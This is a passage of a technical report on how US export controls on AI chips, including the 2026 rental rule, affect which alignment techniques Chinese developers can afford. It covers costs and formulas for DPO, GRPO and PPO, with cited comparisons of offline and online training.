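# How compute restrictions shape the choice of AI alignment techniques in different countries

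## Chip restrictions and what alignment work consumes

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as its developers intend and checking that it does. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, this includes training a model to behave in certain ways, such as refusing to help build a weapon. It also includes testing the finished model and studying how it works inside. All of this runs on the same specialised chips that developers use to build the models. Compute is the processing capacity available for AI work, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOPs) or chip-hours.

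Since October 2022 the United States has limited which AI chips Chinese companies may buy, and since November 2026 it has also limited which they may rent in other countries. A developer with too few chips has to use less compute somewhere, and alignment techniques differ considerably in the amount and kind of compute they use. The limits could therefore affect how Chinese developers align their models as well as how capable those models are. Any effect on alignment would be a by-product, since the rules target military and intelligence uses of AI.

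### The controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad rule on 7 October 2022. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), a law firm's client alert, notes that the government had already sent notices in late August to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and its rival AMD. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the aim of the 2022 rule as restricting exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance, without interfering unduly with commercial trade.

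Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached both of two thresholds: one for arithmetic speed, and one of 600 gigabytes per second for moving data to and from other chips. Nvidia's best product at the time, the H100, exceeded both. Nvidia therefore made a version for China, the H800, that computed as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips at less than half the rate.

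A new rule closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the data-transfer threshold and restricted chips based on their arithmetic speed and their speed per unit of chip area, which brought the H800 under the restrictions. Nvidia's next product for China was the H20, with about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, full-speed links and somewhat better memory.

In April 2025 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the H20 as well, and Chinese orders froze. Nvidia told investors that the requirement covered any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, neither of which the previous rule had restricted. In July 2025, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied President Trump, Nvidia announced that it would receive licences (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI).

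BIS loosened its export rules further in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse exports to China of chips like Nvidia's H200, an H100 with larger and faster memory. BIS began reviewing applications case by case instead. To be eligible, a chip must fall below a limit on arithmetic speed and have less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. A seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half the amount of that product that it ships for use in the United States, and an American laboratory must test the chips before export. The revision gave exporters a chance to apply, and BIS expected about 100 extra applications a year, but it did not guarantee supply. BIS still presumed it would refuse sales to Chinese companies' operations outside China, so a Chinese developer might be able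 to own H200s in Shanghai but was unlikely to in Singapore.

A Chinese developer could rent chips in a third country such as Singapore. A data centre company there would buy the chips, and the developer would use them over the internet without importing anything. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that losing such access entirely could double the time between major releases for one developer, Moonshot AI.

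BIS announced a rule against this route on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to firms headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Officials review applications case by case. The requirement also applies when a data centre changes customers after the chips have arrived. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers or social media users see next, are exempt. A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Chips going to companies with their headquarters or ultimate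 parent in the United States are exempt if whoever exports or transfers the chips reports it.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm alert, gives the threshold for significant computing power as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 comes to about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s, or some 330 of the newer B200s. The count covers a single data centre or a group of data centres networked to work as one. This much computing power is far too little to train a leading model from scratch, but it may be enough for a good deal of alignment work, especially work that a developer can split between unconnected sites.

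Chinese models released before the rental rule took effect are not evidence of what happens without rental, because their developers could still rent advanced chips abroad. Data centres that were already above the rule's threshold also have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Some chips also arrived illegally. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Smuggling would explain the difference, though mismatched trade figures do not prove it. Blablová and Rahman estimate that tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips were smuggled into China, compared with roughly a million less powerful ones that Nvidia delivered legally in 2024.

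### Arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and links

The controls affected the speed of available chips as well as their number, and a chip can be slow in different ways. Arithmetic speed is the number of operations a chip performs per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which it moves data from its memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between chips, and it matters when a model is too large for one chip or when many chips train it together.

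| Chip | Arithmetic speed (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Links (GB per second) | Operations possible per byte read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 3,300 | 900 | 300 |
| Nvidia H800 | 989 | 3,300 | 400 | 300 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 4,000 | 900 | 37 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 3,200 | 540 | 235 |

The H100 and Ascend figures come from Blablová and Rahman, and the H800 and H20 figures are commonly reported specifications. The last column is the first column divided by the second. All figures are peak values. In tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, delivered about 60% of the H100's performance. Huawei's programming layer, CANN, also has a poor reputation among developers compared with Nvidia's CUDA. Huawei announced a successor series, the Ascend 950, in September 2025.

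The last column matters because a language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's parameters, the learned numbers that define it, from memory. A parameter stored in 16 bits takes up two bytes, and using it for one token takes about two operations, so a chip writing a single answer performs about one operation per byte it reads. An H100 can perform 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so its arithmetic circuits sit mostly idle. Writing many answers at once reduces this idle time because the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. Arithmetic becomes the limit at about 300 simultaneous answers on the H100, but at only 37 on the H20.

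Memory matters even more for long answers, because the chip must also read each answer's growing store of intermediate results, which other answers can't share. When memory bandwidth is the limit, an H20 should generate text about a fifth faster than an H100.

When a model instead processes text that already exists, it handles all the tokens together, so one pass over the parameters serves thousands of tokens. The limit is then arithmetic speed, and the H20's is less than a sixth of the H100's. The same limit applies to training on existing text.

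### How much compute China has

Epoch AI has the best estimate for 2026. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's figures, states that China has about 10% of the world's AI compute but about 18% of its AI chips. The average chip in China therefore has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere, which Epoch attributes to weaker chip models and the export controls. The United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and its share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

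Epoch works largely from customs records, since Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips. This method has trouble counting smuggled chips. If it assigns rented chips to the country where they are located, it also understates how many chips Chinese developers could use before the rental rule.

Very large sites are rarer still in China. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, also drawing on Epoch, counts three Chinese sites among the sixty or so largest in operation or under construction in July 2026. Those sixty have the computing power of about 12 million H100s, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Based on these figures and China's 10% share, China would have something like four million H100-equivalents, though the two estimates may not rest on the same basis.

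China's total supply of chips is far larger than any single alignment project needs, so a national shortage does not by itself explain a developer's choice of technique. But dozens of Chinese developers share that supply, and they need much of it to serve their users. A shortage affects alignment work within a company, where the team that wants to run safety tests competes for chips with the team training the next model.

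### What each technique uses

Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text. This stage, called pre-training, uses most of a traditional compute budget and produces a model that can write but does not behave consistently. Developers apply the techniques below after pre-training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers written by people or other models. Because these answers already exist, the chips don't have to generate text during training, and SFT mainly requires fast arithmetic. If the model is spread over many chips, it also requires fast connections between them.

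Offline preference training uses answers that people or models have already ranked or scored, so the model generates nothing during training. In the most common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), each example is a pair of answers to the same question. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before training so that the model does not drift too far. DPO processes two answers per example where SFT processes one. The frozen copy adds a further pass, but the developer can run it once and store the results. The main demand on the hardware is again arithmetic.

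In online reinforcement learning (online RL), the model repeatedly generates new answers, the answers are scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each answer, or each sequence of actions if the model is working as an agent, is called a rollout. Generating rollouts depends on memory bandwidth, and updating the model depends on arithmetic. The updated parameters must then travel over links to the chips that generate the next batch. Online RL is the only technique here that depends heavily on all three resources, and the most complicated to program.

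The classic online method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, the critic, to predict how well an answer will score, and the main model learns from the difference between the prediction and the result. The critic is often as large as the main model and needs its own memory and arithmetic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces the critic by having the model write a group of answers to each question and using their average score as the prediction. If two of eight answers to a maths problem are right, with a right answer scoring 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Training then pushes the two right answers up in proportion to 0.75 and the six wrong ones down in proportion to 0.25. GRPO saves arithmetic and memory space, but it has to generate several answers for each question, so a larger share of its hardware demand is for memory bandwidth.

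Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers or output probabilities of another, the teacher. When the teacher's answers already exist, this is SFT on those answers, and training the student mainly requires arithmetic. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers itself and is corrected using the teacher's probabilities. This again requires rollouts, which need memory bandwidth, but the student gets a correction at every token instead of one score at the end of each answer.

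In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. This requires running the model, many times if a program is searching for attacks, so it needs memory bandwidth but hardly any links between machines. A developer can run a thousand attacks on a thousand separate machines, including older ones, if each machine can hold the model. Red-teaming by hand mostly takes experts' time.

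Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal activity. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that breaks this activity into features that people can try to name, such as one that is active whenever the text concerns deception. The researcher runs the model on a large amount of text, records the activity and trains the SAE on the recordings, which takes computation and a lot of storage. The researcher also needs access to the model's parameters, which outsiders have only if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters.

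Together with the chip table, this complicates the idea that restrictions favour offline methods. The H20 is weak at what SFT and DPO need but strong at generating rollouts. Online RL may still take far more computing in total, because it does everything the offline methods do and generates text as well. But a developer with a stock of H20s could reasonably accept this and still deny that online RL is harder to do on the chips China could buy.

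### Training for harmlessness and training for reasoning

The same training algorithm can improve a model's reasoning or make it harmless, depending on how its outputs are scored. To improve reasoning, a developer gives the model maths problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests, and a program checks the results. To make the model harmless, the developer needs a judgement of whether it refused a dangerous request, or was too cautious and refused a harmless one. That judgement usually comes from a reward model, which is a network trained to predict human preferences, or from another language model that applies written rules.

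Much of the recent growth in online RL has come from training models to reason and, increasingly, to carry out long tasks as agents. A developer can therefore use a lot of compute on GRPO while doing almost no safety work, and careful safety work is possible with SFT and DPO alone. Readers can infer little about alignment from a technical report's mention of online RL unless they know what the model was being trained to do.

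Training a chatbot to decline dangerous requests should take much less compute per rollout than training it to prove theorems, because a refusal takes a few sentences while working through a hard problem can take tens of thousands of tokens. A chip shortage should therefore limit refusal training less. The exception is safety training for agents, where harmful conduct may appear only after a long series of actions and a rollout has to be long enough to include it.

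### Four views of the effect

Four views of how chip limits affect the choice of technique deserve a hearing, and a person could hold more than one of them.

- Scarcity favours offline methods: a developer short of chips trains on fixed sets of ranked answers and cuts back on rollouts, red-teaming and interpretability.
- Scarcity makes online RL cheaper: engineers who cannot buy more chips find leaner ways to run it, and their company ends up using more of it.
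- Software is the tighter limit: online RL needs programs for writing, scoring and updating to work together, and on Chinese chips those programs fail or run slowly even where the chips themselves are fast enough.
- Rules and business models decide: developers choose their alignment work to satisfy regulators and customers, and would choose much the same with all the chips they wanted.

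## The view that scarce chips favour offline preference training

This view rests on the difference in how much computation the two methods need. Unlike offline training, online RL has to generate and score new answers throughout training, so it takes more operations, more memory and more chips running at the same time. If the view is right, a developer that cannot get more chips will train on existing preference pairs and accept any loss of quality.

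### How DPO does without new answers

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the problem that online RL with a reward model tries to solve. The aim is a model that earns high rewards without drifting far from where it began:

```
maximise   average of r(x, y)  −  β · KL(π ‖ π₀)
```

Here x is a question, y is an answer, and r(x, y) is the reward, a number for how good the answer is. The policy π is the model being trained, and π(y|x) is the probability that it answers x with y. The reference π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the policy differs from the reference. It is the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over the answers that π generates. The positive number β sets the size of the penalty for this difference, so a large β keeps the policy close to the reference.

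Online RL approaches the solution by trial and error. The problem also has an exact solution on paper:

```
π*(y|x)  =  π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)
```

The best model, π*, multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of those products over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. There are far too many possible answers to compute that sum. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward:

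```
r(x, y)  =  β log[ π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]  +  β log Z(x)
```

They then used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about how people choose between two options. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ as σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, and Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. With π in place of the unknown π*, the loss for one pair (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) is:

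```
loss  =  −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ]  −  β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] )
```

At the start, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is about 0.69. If β is 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to about 0.63. Pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect on its parameters.

Offline preference training computes its loss entirely from the probabilities that two models assign to existing texts, so the developer doesn't have to generate answers during training or train a separate reward model.

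### Models in memory

DPO needs the policy and the frozen reference. PPO needs both of these plus a reward model and a critic, as Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*. PPO also needs a generation engine, the program that writes the answers, which often holds its own copy of the policy.

A model in training takes up much more memory than a frozen one, because the chips also store the planned change to each parameter and running averages of past changes. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter for a model in training and 2 for a frozen one. If all the models have 10 billion parameters, the totals in gigabytes are:

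| Held in memory | DPO | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, in training | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Frozen reference | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Reward model | – | 20 | 20 |
| Critic, in training | – | – | 160 |
| Copy for the generation engine | – | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 220 | 380 |

These totals leave out working memory. A 10-billion-parameter model of conventional design stores roughly 0.7 gigabytes of intermediate results for each 1,000-token answer it is writing, so writing a hundred answers at once takes about 70 gigabytes. Many newer designs need far less. DPO's models would need three 80-gigabyte chips, as would GRPO's, while PPO's would need five. Saving memory is therefore a strong reason to choose DPO over PPO but a weak reason to choose it over GRPO, which is more commonly used to train reasoning models.

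Online training also tends to need all its chips at once. *SWE-OPD* (2026) compares online and offline versions of on-policy distillation for coding agents. The online version ran writing, scoring and training at the same time on 64 chips. In the offline version, the student wrote all its answers first, the teacher then scored them, and training came last, so each stage could reuse the same 32 chips. The offline version used 416 chip-hours instead of 1,024 for a 9-billion-parameter model, and 768 instead of 2,808 for a larger one. A better online implementation might have narrowed the gap, and distillation is a different method from DPO. But DPO on stored answers can also run in stages, which helps a team that can borrow 32 chips but not 64.

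### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a 10-billion-parameter model on 100,000 questions, with answers of 1,000 tokens each. DPO uses one pair of answers per question, while GRPO uses a group of eight. For each token, reading or writing it (the forward pass) takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to change the parameters (the backward pass) takes about four more.

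| | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 200 million | 800 million |
| Operations per parameter per token: | | |
| – writing the answer | 0 | 2 |
| – reading it with the frozen reference | 2 | 2 |
| – training on it | 6 | 6 |
| Total per parameter per token | 8 | 10 |
| Total operations | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 8 × 10¹⁹ |

GRPO takes five times as many operations as DPO, mostly because it uses four times as many answers. The gap in chip time is larger, because a chip generating text is often idle while data arrives from memory. If generation runs at a tenth of training's efficiency, the two generation operations take as long as twenty training operations. GRPO's 10 operations then take as long as 28 training operations, and GRPO needs about fourteen times as much chip time as DPO. On H100s that reach 40% of their peak speed in training, DPO would take about 11 chip-hours and GRPO about 157.

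The example leaves out several steps that take computing time, and the largest is making the pairs. If the developer's own model has to write the two answers for each question, at the same slow rate, the gap falls from fourteenfold to fourfold. If it writes eight answers and keeps the best and the worst, as developers often do, GRPO takes only about 1.3 times as long as DPO. Most of the saving in the example therefore comes from using answers that somebody else has already generated. Public preference datasets supply such answers, but they come from other models, which affects quality.

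Training a reward model of the same size on the 100,000 pairs and using it to score all of GRPO's answers would instead widen the gap to about sixteenfold. Longer answers also tend to slow GRPO down more, because the chip can generate fewer of them at once.

The result also depends on the type of chip, because the H20 is slow at arithmetic but not at generating text. On one H20, the same DPO run would take about 75 hours and the GRPO run about 390, roughly five times as long. Moving from H100s to H20s slows DPO by a factor of nearly seven, but GRPO by a factor of only two and a half. A developer with H20s therefore has less reason to prefer offline training than one with H100s.

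Someone who holds the view could answer that H20s are also good at serving customers, for the same reason that they are good at rollouts, so using them for rollouts means losing revenue. This reply has some force, but it depends on how busy the chips are. A company with few users at night could run its rollouts then.

### Measured costs

Most published measurements show a gap smaller than fourteenfold. *Ultra-DPO* (2026), which proposes mixing offline pairs with answers from the model being trained, gives figures that imply about 19 chip-hours for ordinary DPO, 31 for GRPO and 58 for PPO, including the training of the reward model. In *TUR-DPO* (2026), DPO took 48 chip-hours on Nvidia's older A100 chips to reach a 65% win rate on a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, and PPO took 67. But *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) found that online RL used 46 times as much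 compute as offline training for a model with half a billion parameters. Much of this spread probably comes from the number and length of the answers and how efficiently each team's software generates text.

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) shows how much the compute needed for offline training depends on where the preference pairs come from. DPO on 10,000 ready-made pairs took 2 A100-hours, and an online method, REINFORCE++, took 6.5. The paper's own offline method took 13.8, about twice as many as REINFORCE++. Only 0.6 of those hours went on training, and the rest went on writing and scoring answers beforehand, although a developer can reuse the finished dataset.

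### What offline training gives up

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO performed at least as well as PPO on summarisation, dialogue and controlling the tone of a text, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In most later comparisons, online training has done better.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on safety. They trained Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, on a public dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons that labels each answer as safe or unsafe. A separate evaluation model classified 41.6% of Llama-2-7B's answers as safe before this training, 55.4% after DPO and 99.5% after PPO.

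Much of DPO's failure came from a mismatch between the pairs and the model's own answers. When the team first fine-tuned the model on the dataset's safe answers, DPO reached 71.8%. When they also removed pairs whose two answers had the same safety label, it reached 95.8%. Finally, they ran DPO in rounds, with the model writing new answers and a reward model ranking them each time, and it reached 99.9%. The resulting model was still less helpful than the PPO model, scoring about 3 points below a reference chatbot on helpfulness, while the PPO model scored 1.7 points above that chatbot.

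An example from the same paper shows where the weakness comes from. Suppose a question has three possible answers. The reference model gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third. The data contain one pair, in which a person preferred the first answer to the second. DPO's loss is then at its minimum for any model that never gives the second answer, including one that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third, which nobody has rated, 90% of the time. PPO would avoid this result because its penalty for drifting from the reference model applies to the answers the model writes.

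DPO did worse on programming. On a set of competition problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO it solved none, and running DPO in rounds raised that only to 3.2%.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of fresh answers. They used the same loss, a close relative of DPO's, for online and offline training and changed only where the answers came from. Online training performed better on all four datasets when the models had drifted equally far from the reference model. The difference in peak performance was smaller for harmlessness than for helpfulness or summarisation.

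The Google DeepMind team then tried to close the gap using only offline training. They saved every answer from an online run and trained offline on the same answers in shuffled order, which helped on only one of the four datasets. Answers from a much better model did not close the gap, and neither did larger models. Using answers close to what the starting model would write did help. But the main models had only 770 million parameters, and the team did not try to equalise compute between the two methods. The results show that online training is better at a given amount of drift from the starting model, but not whether it is better for a given number of chip-hours.

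Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared offline and online training with semi-online versions in between. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often the answer generator received the newest parameters. The generator kept its starting parameters throughout offline training, received new ones after every update in online training, and received them after every 5, 10 or 100 updates in the semi-online versions.

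| Training | Maths problems solved (Math500, %) | Wins on everyday requests (AlpacaEval, %) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 58.9 (every 100 updates) | 81.6 (every 10 updates) |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Semi-online training did about as well as fully online training. The model still has to write as many answers, but the writing and the training can run separately for long stretches, which would help a developer whose chips sit in several places with slow connections between them. A shortage might therefore lead a developer to choose semi-online rather than fully offline training, with little loss of quality.

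The advantage of online training may also be narrow. Li did about 240 training runs with Qwen 2.5, a family of Chinese open-weight models. At 1.5 billion parameters, a variant of GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 percentage points on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems that the models had trained on. On a harder maths test, all five methods Li compared scored within 0.54 points of each other.

Only two studies, one by Xu, Fu and colleagues and one by Tang and colleagues, examined harmlessness separately from other goals. In both, DPO-style training fell less far behind online training on harmlessness, or was easier to repair, than on some other tasks. This suggests a more careful version of the view, in which a developer with a limited supply of rollouts would do best to use them for reasoning and programming, where offline training fails badly, and to train refusals mostly offline.

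### The bill beside pre-training

Both GRPO and DPO use little compute in the worked example compared with pre-training. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Swiss public project trained its first models from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a 10-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text would take 9 × 10²³ operations, about 11,000 times as many as the GRPO run. It would need roughly 630,000 H100-hours, compared with 157 for GRPO and 11 for DPO. Model size hardly affects these ratios, since all three figures grow with it.

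Developers rarely get a run right the first time, but even a hundred GRPO runs of this size would use only about 2.5% as much compute as pre-training. A company with enough chips to pre-train its own model therefore has enough for this much online RL. A cluster at the threshold in the November 2026 rental rule, around 760 H100s, could finish one run in about 12 minutes if it ran at the same efficiency.

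The view would hold only if training runs were much larger or developers much smaller. Some reasoning training is that large, and Besta and colleagues estimate that the most advanced runs take millions of chip-hours. A chip shortage could affect these runs, but they mainly serve to improve maths and programming rather than alignment. Safety training for agents may also grow towards this scale.

Small developers often skip pre-training and start from somebody else's open-weight model, so alignment can account for most of their compute spending. DPO can require little compute in these cases. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a DPO run on an 8-billion-parameter model that took four hours and twenty minutes on four A100s. A shortage of chips also limited Li's experiments at this scale, which included no online RL on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter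 models because each online run needed two chips, compared with one for an offline run.

### Predictions

Widespread use of DPO could seem to confirm this view even if it were false, because DPO is also popular for reasons unrelated to chips, including its simplicity. If scarcity drives the choice, several more specific predictions should also hold.

- At the same date and model size, developers with few chips should train conduct offline more often than developers with plenty. A Chinese company's use of DPO means little if American companies with far more chips use it just as much.
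- The same developer should move towards offline methods some months after its supply tightens, as it did for Chinese companies in October 2023 and April 2025, and back again when supply improves.
- The shift should be strongest among small developers and in training that needs long rollouts, such as safety training for agents. It should be weak for refusals.
- When rollouts are scarce, harmlessness training should go offline before reasoning does.

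Checking any of these requires knowing whether the model wrote new answers during training and what the training was for. The name of the method is not enough. The newest Apertus models went through DPO, but the 8-billion-parameter version used online pairs, and the 70-billion-parameter version used both offline and online pairs. The clearest evidence against the view would be a developer with few chips that ran a lot of online RL for harmlessness.

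## The view that scarcity made online reinforcement learning cheaper

A developer that cannot buy enough chips may still be able to use online RL if its engineers find ways to run it with less compute. DeepSeek, the main example, has used GRPO since 2024, and by the time of *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) its post-training budget had passed 10% of the cost of pre-training. Most work on making online RL more efficient has aimed to improve reasoning and coding, but harmlessness training can use the same software.

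### How GRPO scores a group of answers

For each question x, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer yᵢ receives a reward rᵢ. In the version that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, training then looks for the policy π that does best on this:

```
maximise   average of  min( ρᵢ Aᵢ ,  clip(ρᵢ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Aᵢ )  −  β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

ρᵢ  =  π(yᵢ|x) / π_old(yᵢ|x)
Aᵢ  =  ( rᵢ − mean reward of the group ) / ( standard deviation of the group's rewards )
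```

The penalty for drifting from the reference π₀ works as it did in the derivation of DPO. π_old is the version of the model that generated the answers. Developers usually make several updates with each batch, so π comes to differ from π_old, and the ratio ρᵢ measures how much more likely the answer is under π than under π_old. The advantage Aᵢ measures how much better the answer was than the rest of its group.

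The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1−ε and 1+ε. If ε is 0.2, a good answer stops influencing training once its probability has risen by 20%, and a bad one once its probability has fallen by 20%. This prevents a single batch from changing the model too much.

Suppose a reward model scores four answers to one question. Their mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.255.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
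|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.57 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.39 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.18 |

Training makes A more likely, C slightly less likely and D much less likely. B has no effect because it was exactly average.

When the answers are almost equally good, dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates the differences between their rewards. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, nearly as large as those in the table, although the differences may only be noise in the reward model. DeepSeek-V3.2 leaves out the division, so the same rewards give advantages of 0.01, 0, 0 and −0.01.

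If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group affects the policy only through the drift penalty (*Li²SAO*, 2026). The compute used to write those answers is largely wasted. With right-or-wrong scoring, this happens whenever a question is much too easy or much too hard. It should also happen in refusal training once a model reliably refuses a certain kind of request.

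### What dropping the critic saves

In the earlier example of a 10-billion-parameter model, the critic took up 160 of PPO's 380 gigabytes. A critic for the model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) would typically have 671 billion parameters, like the model itself. At the same 16 bytes per parameter, it would need about 10,700 gigabytes, the entire memory of 134 H800s. More compact number formats would reduce this.

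*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) measured the memory saved by a different method that also avoids training a critic. This method uses a frozen model to predict rewards and needed 27.5 gigabytes, a third less than the 41.43 gigabytes PPO needed.

Dropping the critic also saves arithmetic. This saves considerably more chip time on the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, than on the H100. In the worked example, GRPO took 10 operations per parameter for each token. A critic of the same size would add about eight, two to make its predictions and six to learn from the results. On H100s, this would raise the chip time from about 157 hours to 202, or 29%. On H20s, which are slow at arithmetic, it would raise the chip time from about 390 hours to 690, or 77%.

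DeepSeek also saved time on tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO and GRPO on maths problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the usual setting of λ, which controls how much PPO relies on the critic's predictions partway through an answer. PPO nearly caught up when λ was raised to 1. At that setting, PPO uses the critic only as a baseline to compare the final reward with. GRPO uses the group average as its baseline, which requires no training.

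Some of DeepSeek's reasons for preferring GRPO have nothing to do with chips. PPO's critic has to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, which is hard when a reasoning model often goes back and corrects itself. PPO also usually subtracts the drift penalty from the reward at every token, and DeepSeek suspected that this discourages long answers. GRPO applies the penalty separately from the rewards.

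One drawback of GRPO is that developers often run it with far more answers per question than they use with PPO, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. They can compensate by using fewer questions, but the model then trains on a narrower range of them.

### The critic's return for long agent tasks

GRPO works less well when a model acts as an agent, because the group's average cannot be computed until the slowest rollout finishes. One attempt at a coding task may take minutes while another takes hours. If the chips do other work in the meantime, the finished rollouts become outdated as the model changes.

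Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore brought the critic back. Their method uses one rollout per question and sends it to training as soon as it finishes. They compared it with GRPO, with both methods using batches of 128 rollouts. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates. With a fix for outdated rollouts, GRPO raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, from 23.0% to 27.0%, while the new method raised it to 29.8%. The new method requires more arithmetic because it updates the critic twice for each policy update.

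The Chinese company Z.ai used this method to train GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters. The news article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives another reason for the change. GLM-5.2's tasks ran so long that the team split each attempt into pieces, and it could not easily average the pieces across attempts.

Z.ai's choice counts against a simple version of the scarcity view, because a Chinese developer under the same chip limits as DeepSeek went back to the algorithm with a critic, which needs more memory. But leaving chips idle during slow rollouts is also expensive, so a critic may have been the cheaper option for these tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models whose developers kept a variant of GRPO for agent training but had the chips generate rollouts continuously, adding each one to a batch when it finished.

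### Writing on H20s and training on H800s

Rollouts depend on memory bandwidth. The short answers in a batch finish first, which leaves fewer answers to share each reading of the model's parameters, and the long answers that remain have the most intermediate results to read. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes how this pushes a chip towards the limit of its memory bandwidth as the batch runs. The H20 suits this work because it has slightly more bandwidth than the H800 and rents for much less.

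*AREAL-HEX* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, compared the H800 and H20 chips at rental prices of $5.28 and $1.85 an hour. Per dollar, the H20 generated 2.72 times as many tokens as the H800, while the H800 trained on 3.12 times as many as the H20.

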